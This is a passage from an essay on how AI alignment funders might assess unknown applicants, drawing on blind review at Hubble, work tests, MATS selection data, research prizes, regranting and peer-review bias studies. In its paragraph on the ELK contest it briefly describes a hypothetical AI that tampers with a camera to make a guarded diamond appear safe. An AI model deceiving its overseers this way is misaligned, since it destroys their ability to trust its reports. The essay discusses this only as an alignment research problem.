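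The rise in first-time Hubble investigators is too large and has lasted too long to be chance, and hiding who applied probably contributed to it. The rise is only indirect evidence about uncredentialed applicants, since a tenured professor can be a first-time investigator. None of these figures show whether the panels chose better science.

### What a small grant buys

The main objection to copying Hubble is that a small alignment grant mostly buys one person's time, while a Hubble panel allocates telescope time. If the winning team is mediocre, Hubble still makes the observations, and other astronomers can eventually use the data. If a fund gives an independent researcher $40,000 for six months and the researcher gives up after two, the fund may get nothing in return.

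Astronomers raised a milder version of this objection, fearing that an unqualified team might submit an attractive proposal it could not carry out. The designers added the late check in response. An alignment fund could do the same, but its check would have to be much tougher. Hubble reviewers look only for extreme cases, and Jones tells them that failing to publish earlier data is not enough reason to reject a team. But for an alignment grantmaker, a string of unfinished projects would be among the most useful things to know.

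Revealing applicants' identities late would protect the fund from backing an unsuitable person with a good plan, but it would not help a strong researcher with an unconvincing plan, because reviewers would reject the proposal before learning who wrote it. Alex Turner's 2019 application might well have failed this way.

### The Hubble sequence in an alignment fund

An alignment fund could reduce that problem by allowing proposals to move up as well as down in the second stage. Applicants would send a plan without names and a separate file with their track record and references. A non-voting administrator would check the plans for identifying details and handle conflicts of interest.

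The managers would score each plan, including its risk of doing harm, before opening any applicant's file. They would then open the files for perhaps the best half and score each applicant separately for suitability. Only applicants still in contention would need interviews and reference calls. Managers could fund a middling plan from an outstanding person, but they would have to leave the first score unchanged and explain in writing why they overrode it. With two scores, they could see how much of a decision rested on the idea and how much on the person, which they could not see from the LTFF's single score.

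In such a system, the nurse and the physicist would get the same first reading. The self-taught experimenter could cite their posted experiments in the third person, as Hubble applicants do, and claim credit for them at the second stage. Turner would have needed the managers to set a low threshold.

Careful reading would take part-time managers a long time. STScI has more than 200 reviewers for about 880 proposals and tells them to expect to spend 30 to 45 minutes on each (Peeples 2026, *HST Cycle 34 External Panelist Orientation*). At that pace, reading each of the LTFF's 878 applications once would have taken 440 to 660 hours. A quick masked screen could remove the hopeless plans first.

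A fund would also have to adapt the sequence to its calendar. Hubble's panels can rank proposals before seeing the names because all the proposals arrive by one deadline. Lightcone Commons works in rounds and could do the same. A fund that takes applications all year would have to compare each plan with a fixed standard, and open the applicant's file if the plan met that standard.

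## The case for testing unknown applicants directly

A third view is that a funder should gather new evidence about an unknown applicant, because neither masking nor close reading makes a difference when the applicant's file is empty. The funder could, for example, set the nurse a research task, or pay for two months of work and judge the results. Testing also combines well with masking, since a marker can grade an answer without knowing who wrote it.

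### How well work tests predict performance

In a work test, applicants do a small piece of the job. An alignment funder might give every applicant the same flawed experiment on detecting lies in a language model, and three hours to find the flaw and design a better experiment. At $50 an hour, paying 100 applicants would cost $15,000, about a third of an average Long-Term Future Fund grant. Somebody would also have to write the task and mark the answers.

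Most of the evidence on work tests comes from ordinary hiring. Psychologists measure a test's validity as the correlation between scores and job performance, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. A much-cited 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the validity of work tests at .54. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to .33.

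Some estimates in the 2022 analysis are lower because it used newer data, and others because earlier reviewers had misused a statistical correction. Suppose a firm tests 100 applicants and hires the 20 with the best scores. Those 20 have similar scores, so the link between score and performance looks weaker among them than it would have among all 100. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had hired by other means. Those correlations needed little or no adjustment, and earlier reviewers had adjusted them anyway. Critics replied that such studies sometimes do need a large correction. Sackett and colleagues agree, but think this happens only if the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer using something very similar to the test, which they consider unlikely.

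A validity of .33 is modest. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores above average has about a 61% chance of performing above average. At .54 the chance would be 68%. According to the table in Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, structured interviews, which put the same questions to every candidate, did best in the new analysis at .42, and tests of general cognitive ability fell from .51 to .31. Interview results varied about twice as much between studies as work test results did, so a badly designed interview could easily predict performance less well than a work test.

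Work tests have a more serious problem with newcomers. Sackett and colleagues note in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) that these tests don't suit jobs people learn after being hired. A physicist who has never trained a language model might fail to spot the flawed experiment and still be good at the work a year later. This is the kind of person Bergal wanted the LTFF to take chances on. An interview about the physicist's own past research might be fairer, but Sackett and colleagues could not tell whether structured interviews predict job performance as well for inexperienced candidates.

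These studies also cover jobs in which a supervisor can usually see how well someone is doing the work. They are reasonable evidence that a test can identify people who can run experiments, but much weaker evidence that it can identify people whose theory of alignment will turn out to be right.

### What MATS found when it tested applicants

The closest evidence from alignment comes from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced researchers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 intake, 804 reached the mentors and 126 received offers. The general application takes one to two hours. After that, MATS checks references and uses coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentor.

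One of MATS's tests seems to have worked badly. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of five intakes, looked at CodeSignal, a standard coding test. A randomly chosen admitted applicant would have outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among the fellows, coding scores had almost no correlation with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

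That recommendation seems premature. Only people who got in have ratings, so this is the same problem as with the firm with 20 hires. A weak coder who got in probably had something else to offer, such as unusually good research ideas, which may have earned them as high a rating as the strong coders. The test could still screen out people who can't do the work, even if it is useless for ranking good candidates.

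Written applications did not predict the ratings well either. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything in the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three intakes of 55 to 67 fellows each. Part of that is probably luck, because there were so few fellows.

Many of the summer 2026 mentors also used a test of "research taste", in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top-scoring band as people they might take, compared with 12% in the bottom band. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports a correlation of only .03 between test results and applicants' scores for their written materials, so the test measured something those materials did not. Mentors seem to have known the test results, though, so their choices are not an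 independent check. The test was also easy to cheat on. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took it for misusing AI, and their average score matched that of the top band. A funder would have to supervise its test or design one in which everybody may use AI.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports the most encouraging result for unknown applicants. Fourteen people failed the screen of written materials but advanced because of their coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 people who had only just passed the screen. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25, and the full study ran 31 analyses, so one or two such results could easily be flukes. Being chosen by a mentor is also not the same as doing good research. Still, a direct test is supposed to find promising applicants whom a written screen would miss, and this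 one appears to have done so.

MATS is open to people without doctorates. In its winter 2023–24 intake, 10% of fellows had a doctorate and 48% were still studying for a degree. It is less open to people with the wrong skills or no contacts. An organiser, replying to criticism under *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, wrote that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and care less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. Given those preferences, the nurse with ten pages of theory would probably not be accepted.

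References from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. In one intake, fellows with such a reference later got slightly higher ratings than the others (7.65 against 7.31). But MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that the reference added nothing to the prediction once reviewers' scores were known. The analysis still recommends pointing these references out to mentors, which would help applicants who already know people in the field.

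Unpaid tests favour people with savings or free evenings. Three hours is not much to ask of anyone, but a weekend-long task for each of five funders is a lot. Paying applicants for the test solves most of this problem, and MATS (2026) does so for some applicants to a residency starting in early 2027.

### Prizes for solving a stated problem

A funder can publish a problem and offer a prize for good answers without knowing anything about the people who send them. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a two-person organisation, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In the standard example of the problem, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief or the AI itself might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. ARC wanted a way to train the AI to report what had really happened, even when the people checking its answers would believe the footage.

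Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants proposed a training method, and ARC looked for a case in which it would fail. An entry won at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if ARC then thought of a new one. The design is clever because an entrant could win without solving the problem, and ARC could judge the answer without trusting the person.

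ARC received 197 proposals for its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Not counting the judges' time, that is about $1,400 per entry, which is cheap compared with a grant to each entrant. The contest was mostly a way of finding people to hire, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, and ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

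The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not say that it hid names from the judges of its ELK contest, and entrants shared a Google document with its staff, who would normally have seen who owned it. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* names most of the eight winners but doesn't give their backgrounds, so the results don't show how many were unknown. One winner, listed as "P", asked to remain anonymous. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

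The AI Alignment Awards ran a similar contest on why AI systems learn goals their designers didn't intend and on how to build a system that lets people shut it down. The organisers received 118 entries and gave seven final prizes worth $61,000 in total. In their announcement, they did not describe the winners' backgrounds or say whether judging was blind. One winning team included an adviser to the contest, Ethan Perez, so the organisers paid only the other three members.

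A prize can reveal a researcher's ability even when the idea fails. AI Alignment Awards (2023) gave Thane Ruthenis $11,000 for a proposal. One of the judges, alignment researcher John Wentworth, wrote that it "isn't particularly promising", but that it showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. A grantmaker who had never heard of Ruthenis would have learned more from that entry than from most CVs.

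Losing a contest is much weaker evidence about an applicant than winning one. ARC admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of its contest, and warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. Open Philanthropy said it could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners in its 2023 AI essay contest. Funders should therefore count a prize in an applicant's favour but not hold the lack of one against them.

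Prizes also reward work on problems that the organiser can state and judge. Somebody who thought ELK was the wrong problem had nothing to submit. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a promising idea it had not considered, but its largest award was $20,000, and most entries explored approaches it had already thought about. This suggests that prizes are better for finding people who can do research the funder already understands than for finding new kinds of research.

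Most entrants were also unpaid. If an average ELK entry took 20 hours, the 141 proposals that won no money took about 2,800 hours in total. Entries to an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, according to LessWrong's history of the prize. One participant, commenting on *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, suspected that newcomers gave up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they thought they could produce.

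### Trial grants with renewal

A funder can also pay for a short period of real research and renew the grant if it goes well. MATS partly works this way. For summer 2026, it gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing and free housing for twelve weeks. MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. An independent trial would be cheaper, but the researcher would have no mentor.

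Suppose a fund has $600,000 for applicants it doesn't know. It could make ten grants of $60,000 based on written proposals. For the same total, it could give thirty people $10,000 each, then renew the best six with another $50,000 each. At the $5,000 a month that MATS pays its autumn 2026 fellows, $10,000 covers two months and $60,000 covers a year, excluding computing costs.

If one applicant in ten would do strong work when funded for a year, and the fund cannot tell which from the written proposals, ten grants based on proposals alone would fund one strong researcher on average. Thirty trials would include three on average, but the fund would renew only the applicants with the best fifth of trial results. If ability and trial results both follow a bell curve, the number of strong researchers renewed depends on the trial's validity as follows.

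| Validity of the trial | Strong researchers renewed, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 0.6 |
| .33 (average work test) | 1.2 |
| .50 | 1.5 |
| 1 (perfect) | 3.0 |

If the trials are as valid as an average work test, they do only slightly better than choosing on paper. They also fund fewer weaker researchers for a full year, about five instead of nine, which matters if Bergal was right that weak work damages the field.

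If proposals are informative, the trials can easily do worse than the paper grants, because the ten applicants with the best proposals would be stronger on average than the top thirty. If 15% of the ten were strong, compared with 10% of the thirty, the paper grants would fund 1.5 strong researchers, and the trials would need a validity of about .5 to do as well.

Two months of real research probably predict the next ten months better than a three-hour test would, so .5 seems achievable. But some good alignment projects have nothing to show after two months, and the funder would be judging who writes the best progress report. Staff would also have to assess thirty people twice, which takes far longer than choosing ten grants.

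Trials exclude people who can't leave a job for two months' pay and a one-in-five chance of renewal. A nurse with a mortgage would be foolish to accept those terms. The fund could let people spread the trial over six months of evenings, or give an extra month's pay to those it doesn't renew. It could also use the $15,000 work test to choose the thirty participants from a larger pool, which would cost as much as one and a half trials.

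### Regranting

Regranting relies on the judgement of people who may already know an applicant the grantmaker doesn't. For 2025, Manifund raised $2.25 million and began with ten regrantors, each with a budget of at least $100,000. They typically make grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and the money can arrive in less than a week. Manifund can veto a grant, and it publishes the reasons for each one. It suggests that regrantors spend at least five hours a month on regranting, and asks large donors for an extra 5% to cover its costs.

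SFF's speculation grants delegate the first decision in a similar way. A strange proposal needs only one enthusiastic grantor to reach the panel, which is easier than persuading a committee. But applicants who could not find one have had little chance, since nearly every application the panel evaluated had a speculation grant.

One objection to regranting is that regrantors will fund their friends. Manifund looks for regrantors in different cities, subjects and organisations in order to spot new opportunities, which should at least widen the range of people they know. But it also encourages "local" grants within a regrantor's own network, because other funders are unlikely to know about them.

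In 2024, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ryan Kidd, both regrantors, gave Gavin Leech $9,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy heard about the project through a Manifund post and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. The next year, Leech became a regrantor alongside Nanda. Many of Manifund's 2025 regrantors started as grantees, which Manifund presents as a strength. This shows that someone can rise quickly after a small grant, but also that funders can expand their network by promoting people they already know.

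An early grant can help a project attract more money. Timaeus started with a grant from Manifund's regrantors and later received $500,000 from SFF. Its founder says the first grant let the team begin months earlier, though Manifund's reviewer thinks the later money would probably have come anyway. But one of those regrantors had mentored Timaeus's founder. Ten regrantors know more people than one committee, but they can't vouch for someone none of them has met. Manifund could reserve part of each regrantor's budget for strangers who do well on a work test, to give regrantors a reason to look outside their own circles.

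## Whether a known name changes the verdict

The Hubble figures can't separate the effect of hiding names from that of other changes made at the same time. Several experiments come closer to isolating it by keeping the work the same, or nearly so, and varying what reviewers know about its author. They test for status bias, which means rating the same work higher because its author or institution is prominent. The sociologist Robert Merton called the wider pattern, in which famous scientists get too much of the credit, the Matthew effect. Most of the experiments compare single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote the work but authors don't know who reviewed it, with double-blind review, in which neither side knows who the other is.

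### A Nobel laureate and a novice

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's name changes reviewers' verdicts, using a finance paper by two authors at the same American university. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named neither author, and the 313 people who then sent in reviews had received a manuscript showing Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

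| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

These differences would matter a great deal to an author because the journal had been publishing 93% of the papers it sent back for revision after the first round.

The last two rows matter most for an unknown applicant. Hiding Inoua's name lowered the rejection rate by 17 percentage points, though with only about 100 reviews in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. The benefit was smaller when the invitation named Inoua from the start. People who accepted those invitations were milder than people who accepted an anonymous one, and their verdicts on Inoua's version did not differ significantly from the verdicts on the nameless version. Smith kept his advantage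 whether or not the invitation named him, and his name also made people more willing to review. About 39% of those who replied agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, compared with 31% when it was anonymous and 29% when it named Inoua.

The main weakness is that the study tested one paper at one journal, and few authors are as famous as Smith. Reviewers also knew that their reports would be part of a study of peer review, though not how the experiment was designed. The names "Smith" and "Inoua" might also suggest different national or ethnic origins to a reviewer. That could explain some of the penalty for Inoua, but not why Smith did so much better than no name, unless reviewers imagined somebody quite unlike him.

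### Invented papers and invented authors

Kanu Okike, a doctor in Honolulu, and several colleagues ran a similar test with a made-up study of communication in the operating theatre. They sent it to reviewers at an orthopaedics journal, in one version that named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as the authors and another that named nobody. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), among 119 reviewers, 87% of those who could see the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who could not.

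Okike's team had planted five subtle errors in the paper. Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* that both groups found the same number, less than one on average. So there is no sign that reviewers read the famous authors' version less carefully, although they found so few errors that the test can't reveal much about how carefully they read. They did score that version about one point higher on a ten-point scale. No version carried an unknown author's name, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unknown name lowers a paper's score. It also used only one manuscript at one journal, and Okike acknowledged that several earlier randomised trials at medical journals had found no such bias.

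The best-known experiment of this kind, Peters and Ceci's *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), is much older and much weaker. Peters and Ceci took twelve articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, one from each of twelve leading journals. They replaced the names and affiliations with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for "serious methodological flaws", and 16 of the 18 referees recommended against publication.

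Reviewers who were unreliable but unbiased could easily have produced this result, because the journals normally rejected about 80% of what they received. If each journal had ignored the names and rejected four papers in five at random, they would have turned down at least eight of the nine about 44% of the time. Peters and Ceci thought the reviewers agreed too closely for that, but reviewers who dislike most of what they read will usually agree on rejection, whatever the paper. To settle the question, Peters and Ceci would have had to resubmit some of the articles under the original names, which would have been hard to do without somebody noticing.

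*Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, a literature review by Snodgrass, describes an earlier psychology experiment that did have a comparison group. In it, 68 volunteer reviewers received manuscripts supposedly from either a prestigious university or a little-known college, and the institution made no significant difference. However, reviewers did think a paper was more innovative and more publishable when its fictitious author cited three of their own forthcoming papers. That would be mildly good news for the self-taught experimenter, who has earlier work to cite but no university.

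### Tests on real submissions

Experiments with invented manuscripts allow clean comparisons, but they use only a few manuscripts. Two larger experiments used real submissions to a journal and a conference.

Rebecca Blank ran a two-year experiment on 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review*. An editorial assistant hid the authors' names and affiliations on every other paper that arrived. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports that referees were more critical and acceptance rates lower when the names were hidden. Authors at top-ranked universities, and those at colleges and low-ranked universities, were largely unaffected. Acceptance rates fell for authors at universities ranked in between, by more than seven percentage points in some groups. Foreign authors and authors outside academia also did better when referees knew who they were.

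That result counts against the idea that masking helps outsiders. But an economist outside academia may well have worked at a central bank or a government department, and a central bank's name is itself a credential. A nurse who studies alignment in the evenings has no such credential for masking to hide. The experiment's main weakness is that each paper went through only one kind of review, so Blank was comparing different papers, and some of the groups were small. The assistant also typically checked only the first page for clues to the author's identity, and many referees could probably have worked it out from the rest.

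The journal's board then voted for double-blind review. Laband notes in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* that the editor attributed the vote to Blank's finding that masking changed which papers were accepted, even though she had not clearly shown whom single-blind review favoured. In 2011 the American Economic Association announced that it would return to single-blind review, arguing that anonymity had become hard to maintain and that masking deprived referees of useful information, such as authors' possible conflicts of interest.

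Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, improved on Blank's design by putting every paper through both kinds of review. WSDM is a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They split its reviewers at random into a group that could see names and a group that could not, and assigned two reviewers from each group to each of 500 papers. Then they estimated how an author's standing affected the chance that a reviewer who could see the names would recommend acceptance. Their model was, in simplified form:

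log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × quality + c × prominence

Here p is the chance of a positive review, and prominence is 1 if the paper has, say, a famous author and 0 if not. Quality is the average score from the two masked reviewers. If c is above zero, reviewers who saw the names favoured prominent authors more than the quality of their papers seemed to justify.

A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, an author at a top university by 1.58, and an author at a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A paper with a 25% chance of a positive review would have a 35% chance if one of its authors were famous, and 41% if one worked at a top company. Reviewers who saw the names gave about the same average score as those who didn't, so they seem to have favored some papers at the expense of others. At Blank's journal, by contrast, reviewers who saw the names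 were more generous overall.

The method's weak point is its measure of quality. If papers from top universities really are better, the scores of two masked reviewers will capture that difference only roughly. At WSDM, the correlation between two such reviewers was just .38. Other reviewers will notice some of the quality that the masked scores missed, because they read the paper too. The model can only count their extra approval as an effect of prominence, so the result looks like bias. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) simulated conferences with no bias and showed that, under plausible conditions, the method could still find bias half the time or more, when it should have done so at most 5% of the time.

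Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see the names leaned towards top universities and companies. This made someone who already admired a famous author's work more likely to review it. Stelmakh and colleagues propose comparing the two groups' verdicts on each paper directly, which avoids estimating quality. They do not claim that there was no bias, but the WSDM numbers on their own are not strong evidence of it. The numbers are more believable because the finance and orthopaedics experiments, which have no such problem, found bias in the same direction.

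Some experiments that varied the country or institution behind a piece of research have found little effect. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes an experiment in which English clinicians rated the same research abstracts twice, once with a rich country as the source and once with a poor one. The rich country added 4.5 points out of 100 for relevance and 1.4 for strength of evidence, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports experiments that found only weak evidence of such bias. A Nobel laureate's name probably has a large effect on reviewers, while an ordinary difference in affiliation probably has a small one or none.

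### Race and gender are a different question

One large experiment appears to contradict all this. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, awards Black applicants grants at a lower rate than white applicants. In *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues tested whether reviewers were responsible. They took 48 real NIH proposals, half of which had won funding, and replaced each applicant's name with an invented one that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. They then paid each of 412 scientists $300 to review three proposals, using NIH's own forms and 1-to-9 scale.

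The average gap between white men and each of the other groups was 0.15 points or less, well within the range of chance. Because a study can miss a real gap if it is too small, Forscher and colleagues also tested for a gap of half a point and ruled it out. Half a point is a quarter of the difference between the funded and unfunded proposals in the sample. They repeated the analysis in 4,536 reasonable ways and almost never found a significant bias in favour of white applicants or men.

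This doesn't conflict with the findings on prestige, because the experiment held prestige constant. Every name was invented, so no reviewer could have heard of the applicants, and each proposal kept its original institution whether the applicant was called Greg or Latoya. A reviewer can be biased by an applicant's standing without being biased by their race, gender or origin, and vice versa. Forscher's team made the same distinction, and cited the WSDM results as a reason to think that prestige might still matter at NIH.

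The finding is limited even for race. *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* calls changing the name "a very restrictive test of bias", since race can affect an applicant's whole career, not only the name on the form. An applicant whose mentors neglected them will have fewer accomplishments on their CV, and reviewers who score it lower will pass on that disadvantage even if they aren't prejudiced. The experiment also covered only the first written reviews, not the panel discussion that follows, where Hubble's gender gap seemed to arise.

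The evidence on gender elsewhere is mixed. At WSDM, papers with a female author had 0.78 times the odds of a positive review, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Tomkins and colleagues pooled this result with those of other experiments, they found a significant overall disadvantage for women. But in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers rated women's proposals more favourably than men's when the proposals had weaknesses. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* offers a possible explanation for some of the disagreement. Women who apply for grants tend to succeed about as often as men, except when the review focuses on the quality of the researcher instead of the proposal. Alignment funders put a lot of weight on the researcher, so the NIH result should not reassure them much.

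### Whether the reviewers were wrong

A reviewer who changes their verdict on seeing a name may be making a mistake, or may be using evidence sensibly. Suppose a reviewer would give a paper 6 out of 10 without knowing who wrote it. They know from experience that papers by established researchers deserve 7 on average and papers by newcomers deserve 4. They know their reading is unreliable, so they give it the same weight as the relevant average. They will score the paper 6.5 if an established researcher wrote it and 5 if a newcomer did. If the bar is 6, the paper passes only if an established researcher wrote it. Yet over hundreds of papers, this reviewer will make fewer errors than one who ignores names, if the averages are right.

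None of these experiments can rule this out, because none had an independent measure of how good the work was. Peters and Ceci saw this problem and recommended blind review only if the bias "proves to have no validity, or negative validity". The low agreement between WSDM reviewers even supports looking at names, since someone whose own reading is that unreliable has good reason to want other evidence.

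Still, some of the reviewers' ratings are hard to defend this way. Reviewers rated Smith's version of the finance paper higher on all six questions they answered, including whether its figures and tables were appropriate. A laureate's reputation is some evidence that a difficult argument is sound when the reviewer can't fully check it, but it is hardly evidence about a table the reviewer can see. When a good impression of one thing spreads to everything else, psychologists call it a halo effect.

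Snodgrass also describes a small study of 57 manuscripts at a paediatrics journal. Authors with more publications got better scores, with a correlation of .45 among masked reviewers but only .14 among reviewers who knew the names. If that holds up, experienced authors wrote better papers, and reviewers could tell without knowing who wrote them. It also suggests that knowing the names can make reviewers less favourable to experienced people, the opposite of what happened with Smith.

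Even when an applicant's name is informative, a fund has good reason not to show it to every reviewer. If five fund managers read a plan separately, one will be too harsh and another too generous, and their errors will partly cancel out in the average. If all five mark the plan down because they have never heard of the applicant, averaging won't correct the error. A fund would do better to collect five opinions of the plan and then consider the applicant's record once. Even if favoring known names works on average, it fails strong newcomers, the people a fund with open applications hopes to find.

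### From finished papers to proposals

All the experiments that found an effect of prestige used finished papers. Forscher's team used proposals but didn't vary prestige, while NIH's own redaction experiment removed applicants' identities instead of replacing them. The closest evidence on prestige in grants is *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (2024), which concerns an award for young scientists. Reviewers of the first short applications stopped seeing applicants' identities in 2021, and the advantage of prestigious institutions shrank. But different people applied in different years, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Hubble one.

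Names probably influence alignment grantmakers more than they influenced these reviewers. A plan leaves more for the reader to fill in than a finished paper does. Forscher's reviewers had a month for three proposals and had to justify their scores in writing. William Cox, one of the researchers, told UW–Madison in *No race or gender bias seen in initial NIH grant reviews* that bias is less likely to appear when people have plenty of information, take their time and are accountable. A grantmaker skimming hundreds of applications for reasons to reject them has none of these advantages.

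Some of that extra influence would be legitimate, since a grantmaker is also judging whether the applicant can do the work. The size of any penalty for being unknown is much harder to guess. Inoua was a novice only compared with Smith. He had a university post and a few citations, and an applicant with neither might do worse. But alignment funders say they want to find unknown people, and the finance reviewers weren't trying to do that.

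A fund could measure this itself. It could pick 200 applications from people none of its managers knew and have two randomly chosen managers read each one, the first with the name and CV and the second without. The difference in approval rates would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a penalty as large as Inoua's. The only real extra work would be reading each plan a second time.

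## What a track record predicts

A grantmaker who favours applicants with a strong record may be swayed by prestige, or may be right that good researchers tend to keep doing good work. Large public funders have made enough grants for economists and sociologists to test whether a strong record predicts good work.

### What NIH reviewers add to the CV

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha asked whether NIH's reviewers could tell anything about a proposal that wasn't already on the applicant's CV. For 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, they counted the papers each grant led to within five years and the citations those papers received up to 2013. NIH gives proposals a percentile score, on which lower is better. The table shows how much less a grant produced, on average, if its score was one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse.

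| What Li and Agha held constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Field and year | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's past papers and their citations | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

The applicant's past papers partly explain why the scores predict citations. When Li and Agha controlled for those papers, the gap in citations shrank from 19.6% to 15.2%. Controlling for the rest of the CV made almost no further difference, so reviewers weren't predicting well just by rewarding seniority or famous universities.

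The last row doesn't isolate the value of the idea, because NIH's reviewers knew who had applied and had to rate the investigator as well as the plan. If a reviewer had heard that a well-published applicant never finished projects, that knowledge would have made the score more accurate, but it wouldn't appear in Li and Agha's data.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. The scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity, and 17% of the grants with a perfect score produced no citations.

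The two results are compatible. Li and Agha's average grant earned 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 44 citations, but the standard deviation was 574. A difference of 44 citations matters to a funder with thousands of grants, but it barely helps a funder choose between two proposals. An alignment fund that makes a few dozen grants a year is much closer to the second case.

The scores may also be better predictors than they look. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) points out that funded grants have a narrow range of scores, the same problem that affects studies of hiring tests. NIH funds few poorly scored grants and picks those for special reasons. It also negotiates with applicants to fix weaknesses that reviewers found. Both authors worked at the NIH centre that runs peer review, so they had a reason to defend it, but the objection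 is sound.

Results elsewhere are mixed. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), scores for 6,873 grants at NIH's heart institute were barely better than chance at identifying the grants that led to a paper in the most-cited tenth. At a biology funder, scores for 227 funded projects correlated moderately with later citations.

### One success or several

*Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) found that the typical researcher with one paper in the most-cited tenth in 2022 had none in a later year, while the typical researcher with more than one went on to write at least one more. A single highly cited paper can come from a lucky collaboration, but writing several in a year probably requires some lasting ability.

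A single hit still has some predictive value. Even if only 40% of researchers with one such paper had written another, that might be far above the usual rate. Several hits are also less impressive if the researcher runs a large laboratory whose members do most of the work.

Judging by track record favours a self-taught experimenter with three years of posts over somebody with one celebrated post. An alignment funder would have to look at all the posts, including those about failed experiments, because applicants link to their best work. Citations are also a poor guide to the quality of forum posts, because a good result may attract comments and votes but few formal references.

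### Reviewers who already know the work

The people best able to judge a researcher's track record usually work on the same problems, which also gives them a motive to favour it. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) measured both reviewers' expertise and their bias at NIH. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

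Better researchers get more citations, so Li couldn't simply compare applicants whose work reviewers had cited with applicants whose work they hadn't. But NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four years, and temporary members, who are similarly qualified but have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. To judge the quality of rejected proposals, Li looked for papers on the same subject that the applicant published too soon for the proposed grant to have paid for them.

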